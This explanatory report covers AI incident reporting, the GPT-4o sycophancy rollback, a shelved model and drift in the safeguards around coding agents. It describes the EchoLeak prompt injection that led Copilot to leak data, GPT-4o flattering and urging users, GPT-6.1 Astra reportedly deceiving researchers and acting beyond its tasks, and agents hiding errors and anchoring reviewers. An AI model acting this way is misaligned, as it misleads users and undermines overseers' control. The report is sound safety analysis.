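A regulator could combine information that developers, deployers and victims hold separately, if they all had a way to report it. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. They define incidents as events that caused harm and *near misses*, which could have done so. They set out design options rather than a single scheme, but favour collecting reports from several groups when knowledge is scattered. One study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the databases of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

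Ezell and colleagues focus on what causes incidents involving AI agents. They sort the causes into three groups: how a company built the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in how the agent observed, interpreted, decided or acted. Investigators need different evidence for each. For example, a faulty tool may appear in an error log, while a misunderstood request may appear only in the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

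Current law asks for much less than these proposals:

| | Proposals of 2025 | American state frontier laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Harm and near misses | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incidents |
| Who reports | Companies, staff, users, victims and others | Developers must; the public may | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Contents | Exact model version, tools, and relevant parts of the activity log with sensitive data removed | In California: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | In a 2025 draft of the code of practice: the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, including the model's outputs |

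California's short form is reasonable for a first warning, when an agency mainly needs to know quickly whether people are in danger, but it is a poor basis for learning why the incident happened. Wei and Heim suggest reporting in phases, with a brief notice soon after discovery and a fuller account once the company has investigated.

In 2025 security researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to office documents and mail. Hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices describe what happened but not why the agent complied. It may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These causes need different fixes,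 so outsiders can't judge Microsoft's fix without a fuller account that identifies the cause.

The state laws would probably not require anyone to report a similar flaw today, because it involves neither deaths nor an obvious catastrophic risk. The public databases would record it, but they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and hold no activity logs. Detailed information about ordinary agent failures therefore stays mostly with the companies involved.

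### Aviation's confidential reports

Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. The state frontier laws concentrate on events so severe that a regulator might wait years for the first report. Other developers would learn something from an incident in which an agent began deleting shared files and was stopped in time, but the laws would not normally require anyone to tell them about it.

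Aviation collects such cases through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report problems to it. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA, which is the regulator, cannot use them to punish anyone. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had shown.

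The American railway regulator copied the design, setting up a similar confidential system that NASA also ran. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient was evidently not enough to make the system work. The FAA had also involved the industry early in designing its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

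Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join as readily as airlines did. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to disclose technical details, and the industry has almost no unions. A general-purpose model can also fail in a hospital, a bank or a school, whereas aviation incidents stay within aviation. These difficulties are serious, especially for deployers, but developers may be easier to persuade than the railways, since only a dozen or so companies have published frontier safety frameworks.

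Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, was developing a confidential repository of AI incidents, which would be a step towards a shared channel. The repository's usefulness will depend on whether companies contribute cases that would embarrass them.

### Burden, secrecy and liability

Companies could reasonably object that reporting takes up the time of the people who should be fixing the problem. Reporting requirements can also multiply, as they have in American cybersecurity, where there are at least 45 federal requirements across 22 agencies and some duplicate each other. Frontier developers already face reporting rules in three states and the EU. One remedy is a single point of contact like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the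 right agency.

The volume of reports looks manageable. OpenAI's monitor produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, a rate of about 2,400 a year, while aviation's confidential system has averaged more than 40,000 reports a year since it began. Finding people who can understand the reports is likely to be harder. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate AI incidents in depth.

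Secrecy is a harder problem because the most useful records are often the most sensitive. An agent's log can contain a patient's history or a company's plans, and detailing a weakness could help an attacker. Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the complete one for investigators. Wei and Heim note that other industries have often handled security flaws and safety incidents through separate systems, because publicity helps with safety hazards but can make a security flaw worse.

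These measures protect secrets, but they can also prevent others from learning from mistakes. If only the regulator reads a report, a second developer may repeat the mistake. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends. The yearly summaries under the state laws provide limited reporting on trends, but a developer whose agents may have the same fault needs to know sooner.

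Fear of liability is the most direct deterrent to reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of legal proceedings. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also write less down, which leaves their engineers with less to learn from.

Legal protection would encourage reports, but it could also shield a negligent company from its victims' claims. Wei and Heim found that reporting schemes rarely manage to serve both learning and accountability, so they propose separate systems. Reports of severe harm would go to a regulator that can impose penalties, and reports of near misses would go to a body that cannot. Protecting near-miss reports does little harm to victims because nobody has been hurt. The distinction could be hard to apply if a company reported a near miss, failed to fix the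 cause, and then hurt someone. In that case, a sensible law would protect the report but not the failure to act on it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A report of a fault is most useful if someone can then withdraw the product. A carmaker can trace many of its cars through their registered owners, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once. The developer loses this ability when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them and run the model privately. It can remove the file from its website, but the copies still work, and the developer receives no logs from them.

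One result, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described on 24 November 2026, was a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents to search for weaknesses, originally built so that organisations could test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to wide access to this software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

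An API is a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and an illegal reseller sells access to somebody else's connection. Unlike with open weights, the developer still runs the model and can close the reseller's account or withdraw the model altogether. But the developer sees the reseller rather than the attacker, who can move to another reseller, so it cannot reliably cut the attacker off.

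Developers can do little about attacks through copied weights, so most of the defensive work is left to the people under attack. NCSC's warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), therefore advises organisations on how to defend themselves. Martin reports that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, that they were noisy and so easy to detect, and that established good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agency added that future tools might be stealthier.

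Individuals may have no defence, because no precaution comparable to a software update protects someone whose photographs are already public. Li and colleagues found many incidents involving fake pornographic images, and every tool they could identify in them was built on an open model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

None of this settles whether developers should publish weights, because open models are cheap to use and independent researchers can study them closely. But publication is open-loop control, like firing the artillery shell in Rasmussen and Svedung's example. Feedback from one open model can improve only the next one, so developers have to rely more on testing before publication than they would for a model they could withdraw.

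### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that keeps a model internal can still withdraw it, but outsiders can observe almost nothing about it. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

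OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply gives outsiders a way to check the employees' concerns.

The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't include the number of colleagues who agree with them, so it is better evidence of a dispute inside the companies than of any particular hazard. Even so, Mills made the dispute public when no official channel had. Under the state laws, agencies receive summaries of the risks from internal use, but the companies write those summaries and could easily omit a disagreement among staff.

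Anthropic is right about internal use, since a coding agent can do serious harm inside the company. But while the agent is used only internally, no deployer notices its faults, no independent researcher tests it, and no member of the public complains, so there is nobody else to find the faults that the developer's own tests miss.

Outside evaluators could provide some of this missing feedback without a public release. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes, including access on a company's premises, through which investigators could examine a model involved in a severe incident. They cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. But a test tied to a release date never happens if the company doesn't release the model. A more suitable trigger for testing powerful internal models would be the day staff begin to use them for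 real work.

### Lawsuits as slow feedback

People who have no other channel to a developer can sometimes sue it. Li and colleagues cite copyright holders who sued over the collection of training data, and describe such routes as indirect and inefficient. But courts have an advantage over the frontier reporting laws because they can consider harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

State attorneys general can also sue on the public's behalf. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

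As a control loop, a lawsuit has a very long delay. Someone has to suffer harm, connect it to the model and find a lawyer, and then the court has to hear the evidence. By the time it rules, the developer may have replaced the model several times. A judgment can still change how the developer designs and advertises later models, and the prospect of one may make the developer more careful from the start.

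Courts can also force companies to hand over documents that no regulator has requested, but the public may never see them. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects secret. Such a settlement compensates one victim but does not warn other users or developers.

### Rules that take years

Detailed rules could close some of these loops, but they would arrive late. If a rule took Rasmussen's six to ten years to write, one that an American agency started now would be ready between 2032 and 2036. New models can appear within months of each other, and the deployment patterns the rule described might be gone by then.

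Goal-based rules, such as the "general duty" of American employers, avoid much of this delay because people who know the work decide the details and can revise them without waiting for a legislature. Rasmussen cites the view that this duty had substantially improved the regulator's ability to protect workers. A comparable duty for deployers might require a hospital to prevent recognised hazards from AI-written notes, regardless of how its software worked.

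This flexibility has a drawback. Rasmussen expected safety to become one of several criteria in ordinary operational decisions, with the safety organisation merging into line management. That may work in a plant whose managers understand its dangers well. At a frontier developer, it would add to the deadline pressure that Mylius described, which is a reason to keep an independent safety team as well.

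A general duty also covers only recognised hazards, and when an AI agent fails in a new way, perhaps only the company where it failed knows. Incident reports can make the failure a recognised hazard if other companies hear of it. Rasmussen notes that goal-based rules have typically required companies to show their safety documents to local officials and the people at risk, as well as to the agency. But incident reports under the state frontier laws stay out of the public record, so a hospital may never learn that the model in its software has failed elsewhere.

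Reporting requirements need to be more precise than a general duty to report. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who exploited unclear demands for safety documents by giving regulators confusing answers and denying that defects concerned safety. Some state data breach laws had a similar weakness. They exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report its theft even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

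## What does the model show about a real deployment failure?

Outsiders seldom learn how a frontier developer came to release a faulty system. One exception is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too much, a fault AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and reporters later interviewed its employees, so an analyst can trace the failure back through the layers of control.

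### From release to withdrawal

The dates come from the second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Weekend of 26–27 April | Staff watch early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday see that the model is misbehaving |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the problem |
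| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration finishes after about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days, and roughly half of that passed before OpenAI decided to act. Users complained right away, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

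More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a fault in the default model could reach many people in one weekend.

### What changed in training

In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer a model writes, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

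OpenAI believes that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the remaining weight, the totals are:

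- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once *w* exceeds one third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if engineers tested it separately. But together the two changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

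OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before releasing it, so a bad mixture of rewards explains how the fault arose but not how it got past the tests.

### What the tests showed

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No reported obstacle to release |
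| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

Only some of these checks could stop a release. OpenAI treated its safety evaluations as blocking, but used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track overall progress. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

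The user trial seems to have mattered most. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The sources disagree about the expert testers. OpenAI wrote that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. But OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and some of the employees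 spoke anonymously, so neither account is conclusive.

The disagreement affects the remedy. If nobody named the problem, the people deciding on the release had poor feedback and needed a better test. If the testers did name it, the people deciding had good feedback but made a bad decision, and a new test might not have changed that decision.

OpenAI released the update because trial users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't name the person who made it in either of its accounts. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't identify who made the final decision either.

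### The decisions on an AcciMap

An *AcciMap* is a diagram that places the decisions behind an accident on the levels of society where people made them. Rasmussen and Svedung used six levels, from government down to physical events and equipment. The analyst starts from the events and works upwards, linking each one to the decisions that made it possible, including ordinary decisions that broke no rule. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide for investigators, offers a test for each link: without the cause, the effect would probably not have happened. Analysts sometimes relabel the levels to suit an industry, and five are enough for GPT-4o:

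| Layer | Decision | Belief | Feedback available | Feedback or power lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | No check before release | None on record | Public complaints, after the release | Notice of the update, a duty on OpenAI to report the fault |
| Company incentives | Executives treat returning users as a main measure of success | People return because ChatGPT is useful | Daily and weekly usage | A routine measure of whether heavy use is good for people |
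| Launch decision | Release despite testers' doubts | Users' approval outweighs testers' impressions | Test scores, user trial, testers' comments | A sycophancy score, a rule for when scores and testers disagree |
| Testing staff | Report that the model feels off | Something is wrong with its manner | Their own conversations with it | A measurement to support them, power to stop the release |
| Model and its training | Engineers add user ratings to the reward | Each change improves the model | Separate tests of each change, general tests of the combination | A sign that the changes combine badly |

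Testers found the model's manner disturbing, which was an important warning, but no rule required anyone to act on it. A failed safety evaluation could have stopped the release, whereas the testers could only offer an opinion. OpenAI weighed their "subjective flags" against quantitative results that looked good.

Another warning had come a month earlier, in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked several senior colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. OpenAI did not yet search conversations for signs of distress, so its leaders had only anecdotes and could not tell how common the problem was.

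User approval also served as a proxy for safety in both training and the trial. Training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model better at earning them, so the model would probably have scored well in the trial whether it had become more helpful or merely more flattering. The trial looked like an independent barrier but shared a weakness with the training process it was meant to check. This weakness is worse because users can rate an answer within seconds but may need weeks to discover that it was bad advice.

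Counting how often people return has a similar weakness. OpenAI's spokesperson told the New York Times that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are a reasonable measure for most products, but OpenAI already had some evidence against relying on them. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but the result was reason enough not to treat usage as a sign of wellbeing.

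Regulators reacted much more slowly than OpenAI did. California's frontier law took effect eight months after the update. The New York and Illinois laws list four kinds of incident, and excessive flattery would not normally count as any of them. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, a coalition of 42 states wrote to OpenAI and four other companies in December 2025, urging them to protect vulnerable chatbot users. The coalition subpoenaed OpenAI six months later, about fourteen months after the update, and plaintiffs were still filing lawsuits over chatbot harm in October 2026.

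### Was it just a bad training signal?

OpenAI at first gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The teams that examined HH reached a similar conclusion. Engineers can fix this problem, and they can test the explanation by retraining the model without the new signal. An AcciMap includes the same cause on its bottom layer.

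The upper layers help explain why several checks failed to stop the update. They also suggest that removing one signal would not be enough, because a different training change could produce another fault that users liked.

They also help explain why OpenAI then went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A rollback restores whatever faults the earlier version had, and here the company accepted a milder form of sycophancy to keep a more capable model.

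The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. These figures suggest that an investigation limited to HH would have missed much of the problem, though they don't measure the harm done by the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

HPOG's test shows that the layered explanation is harder to prove. The launch decision passes easily, since the update would not have been released without it. The missing sycophancy evaluation probably passes too. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022, so it was feasible, but somebody at OpenAI would still have had to act on a bad score.

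The case against the company's incentives is weaker, because executives with no interest in daily usage might also have trusted a trial in which people preferred the new model. The regulatory layer is on this map mainly because every AcciMap has a place for regulators. It fails the test, since even a law like California's would not have required an agency to approve the update.

Rasmussen and Svedung designed the diagram to find decisions that people could improve, and explicitly did not judge it by how truthfully it represents the facts. That is a sensible aim for engineers, but a decision's place on the diagram does not prove that it caused the accident.

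Different analysts may also draw different maps. In *'Remixing Rasmussen'*, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMaps and found that 15 gave no details of how the analysts had built them. The maps contained between 7 and 71 causal factors, with an average of 38. They cite a detailed investigation by Branford, who concluded that AcciMaps don't always identify the right causes or the best remedies. They defend the method because it is easy to use and helps people from different specialisms discuss an accident. For GPT-4o, the map is most useful as a list of questions to put to OpenAI.

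### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI announced that it would:

- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it, even if user trials look good
- sometimes let volunteers try an update and comment on it before launch
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
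- improve its offline evaluations and user trials, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the published principles for their behaviour
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is the most important because it gives the testers' judgement some authority. A new sycophancy evaluation would catch a repeat of this fault, but a tester might notice one that nobody has yet learned to measure. HPOG also advises investigators to name the party responsible for each recommendation, but OpenAI's list names nobody. Outsiders therefore can't tell who would block the next launch, a gap similar to the control actions without owners that Carlucci and colleagues found.

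The list also does not address the company's incentives. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told all employees that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, was less quick to validate users, and outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o. The people responsible for that improvement now had to defend it while the company pursued a usage target.

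### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

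OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's report that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

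This is good evidence that test results can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even an important one. It also suggests a change since April 2025, when the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was easier than the one about GPT-4o, though. In 2025 the formal tests looked good and the doubts came from people's impressions, whereas in 2026 the tests revealed the problem. Few executives would want to defend releasing a model that lies to its developers. The decision did not test the harder promise, which was to block a launch on a tester's judgement even when the formal results look good.

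Other circumstances may have made it easier to hold the model back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new flagship to sell. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general had also demanded that it stop the testing behind a recent security breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the September decision came from OpenAI's ordinary release process and how much from the attorneys general's demand.

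A release gate also controls only what leaves the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July 2026 breach came from experimental models during internal testing. If so, even a very strict release gate would not have prevented it.

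## Why do safeguards weaken when nobody breaks a rule?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong within days, but safeguards can also weaken over months or years while everyone involved does a reasonable job. Safety researchers call this *drift*. The organisation moves gradually toward unsafe operation through adjustments that each make sense locally.

### Three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails financially if work crosses the first, and staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second. If it crosses the third, the work no longer meets the conditions for safe operation, and an accident may follow if nobody can reverse the step.

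Instructions always leave some details open, such as how long to spend on a check, and people settle them slightly differently from day to day. Rasmussen compares this variation to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variation alone would not move work in any particular direction, but managers reward cheaper ways of working, and staff notice which ways take less effort. Both pressures push work away from the boundaries of cost and workload and toward the boundary of safety. *Going Solid*, a paper that applies the model to patient safety, calls the model "descriptive rather than normative", meaning that it explains where work tends to go without recommending it.

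The pressures are uneven because people feel cost and effort every day, while the faults that safeguards catch are rare. An engineer who skips a second check of some code saves ten minutes every time and may never encounter a fault that the check would have caught.

Safety campaigns try to counteract these pressures, but Rasmussen warns that they work only while they continue. A training day in January has to offset deadline pressure that lasts all year. A wider safety margin may not help for long either, because people adapt to it. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, may use the extra grip to drive faster. If the new design also gives less warning before people lose control, it can leave them less safe than before.

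Drift can happen without misconduct, though it often involves people departing from written rules. Rasmussen argues that in practice people never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can disrupt an office by working exactly to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everybody else did.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, report at least 2,000 deaths, 10,000 permanent disabilities and 200,000 injuries. The plant had a cooling system for the stored chemical and an alarm to warn staff if the chemical became too warm. Before the accident, managers switched off the cooling and raised the alarm threshold to match.

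Once the tank was warm, raising the alarm's threshold would have looked sensible, since staff soon ignore an alarm that never stops. But the decision to save on cooling had now weakened the alarm as well as the cooling itself. The alarm would still have worked when tested, but it would have left staff less time to respond.

The Indian government blamed the Bhopal accident on improper maintenance. Marais and Leveson argue that the plant had been moving for many years toward a state in which almost any change in usual behaviour could cause an accident. Rasmussen draws the same conclusion from court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical plant at Flixborough in England. All four cases ended in disaster, and courts don't report on organisations that took the same shortcuts without having an accident, so the cases show that drift can lead to an accident but not how often it does.

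### How a good record weakens oversight

Marais and Leveson describe drift as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, a high accident rate leads to close oversight, which brings the rate down. After some years without accidents, the oversight starts to look expensive and unnecessary, so managers under budget pressure cut training and inspections. Risk then rises, but accidents don't follow immediately, so the cuts seem harmless.

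One example is the American space agency NASA, which built one of the best safety programmes of its time after a fire on the Apollo launch pad in 1967. Nearly two decades later, the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that NASA had reduced or reorganised several of its safety organisations. The apparent reason was a belief that "routine" flights needed less safety work.

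A hypothetical example shows why a good safety record can be so misleading. Suppose a plant has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each quarter. Managers cut inspections by a tenth every quarter for two years, and the risk rises in inverse proportion. By the end, inspections have fallen to 43 per cent of their original level and the quarterly risk has risen to 2.3 per cent. The plant still has an 88 per cent chance of getting through the two years without an accident, compared with 92 per cent if managers had made no cuts. Two years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the cuts were safe.

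*System dynamics* is a way of simulating such loops on a computer. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* applies it to an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. In the simulations, the limit of what the organisation treats as acceptable drifts until the organisation is "flirting with the margin" and runs a very high risk of catastrophic failure. The model reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described in a variety of scenarios. This is a useful check on his reasoning because it shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift. It is weaker evidence about real organisations because the model was built from his account.

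### Four safeguards under one pressure

Companies usually rely on several safeguards, so a small decline in each may not sound serious. Suppose that an AI developer has four, such as an automated test, a code review, a monitor and a final audit, and that each misses 10 per cent of problems. If they miss problems independently, the share that passes all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows what happens to that figure when the safeguards weaken or fail together. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

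| Situation | Average miss rate of each safeguard | Problems that pass all four, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards | 10% | 1 |
| One safeguard drifts | 30% for one, 10% for the others | 3 |
| All four drift | 30% | 81 |
| All four lapse in the same busy weeks | 10% | 92 |
| All four have the same blind spot | 10% | 200 |

When one safeguard gradually weakens, the other three keep the damage small, but if the same deadline or budget weakens all four, 81 times as many problems get through. This happens even though no safeguard has changed dramatically and each still catches most of the problems that reach it.

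The last two rows show that safeguards can fail together even if their average quality never changes. In the busy-weeks case, each safeguard misses 5 per cent of problems in nine weeks out of ten and 55 per cent in the tenth, when everyone is rushing to finish a launch. Nearly all the problems that get past all four safeguards do so in the rushed weeks. In the blind-spot case, 2 per cent of problems are of a kind that none of the four can detect, so 200 in every 10,000 get through. All other problems add less than one to that total.

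A company that tested each safeguard separately would measure an average miss rate of 10 per cent in both cases and might wrongly conclude that only 1 problem in 10,000 gets through. Rasmussen points out that nuclear engineers also rely on the assumption that defences fail independently, because a failure of every defence at once should be too rare to observe.

AI makes this assumption harder to defend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems are more likely than human employees to fail in the same way. Ten copies of one model share habits and knowledge gaps that would vary among ten human reviewers. If a company uses one model to write code, review it and monitor the sessions, it may have fewer independent safeguards than its diagram shows.

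### Ordinary work at an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), devised by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to look for this kind of weakening at their generic developer. An analyst using STPA asks how a control action could be unsafe, while one using FRAM assumes that the controls work as designed and asks whether ordinary variation could still combine to cause harm.

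The analyst first lists the *functions*, or activities, that make up the work. Each can have up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, any conditions that must hold beforehand, the resources it uses, whatever regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other, so variation in one can spread to the next. "Resonance" occurs when several functions are near the lax limit of their acceptable range at the same time and their effects combine.

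The researchers described the coding agent's work with six functions:

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Software engineer |
| Write and run code changes | Agent and its software environment |
| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated checks and human reviewers |
| Monitor the agent | Monitoring system and human reviewers |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers |
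| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, company leaders, platform and security staff |

Policies and permissions affect the first four functions at once. The decision to integrate a change draws on the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and, in principle, the monitor's risk score. But Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that examines an agent's session only after it ends, so the code may already be in use when the score arrives.

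The researchers derived four patterns from this diagram. In *correlated control drift*, the safeguards weaken together because they respond to the same pressures. Staff accumulate exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the volume of code grows. Suppose that reviewers have 100 hours a week for 200 changes, or 30 minutes for each. If agents raise the number to 600, each change gets ten minutes, but the company still obeys its rule that a person must review every change. The missing policy owners that the researchers found elsewhere make this pattern more likely, because nobody is responsible for reviewing all the adjustments together.

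A *model swap discontinuity* can weaken safeguards suddenly. When the company upgrades the agent, the monitors are still calibrated to the old model's habits and abilities. A monitor that recognised the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new model's, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

*Codebase saturation* is much slower. The agent adds code, tests and documentation to the codebase, then reads that codebase as background for its next task. If the agent tends to hide error messages instead of dealing with their causes, a reviewer might object at first. After a year, hidden errors could be common in the code and the agent's own tests could accept them, so the next example would look normal. The agent thus gradually influences the standard by which people and programs judge its work.

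In *rationale-anchored review*, a reviewer receives the agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. A reviewer who reads that a change "fixes a timeout" tends to check that claim and may not ask what else the change does. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Hiring more reviewers would therefore help with the growing volume of code but not with this problem. Showing reviewers the code before the explanation might reduce it.

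Of the four patterns, only correlated control drift and codebase saturation are forms of drift. A model swap is sudden, and a reviewer can be anchored by the first explanation an agent ever writes. In all four, the controls appear intact, and a company could have all four at once.

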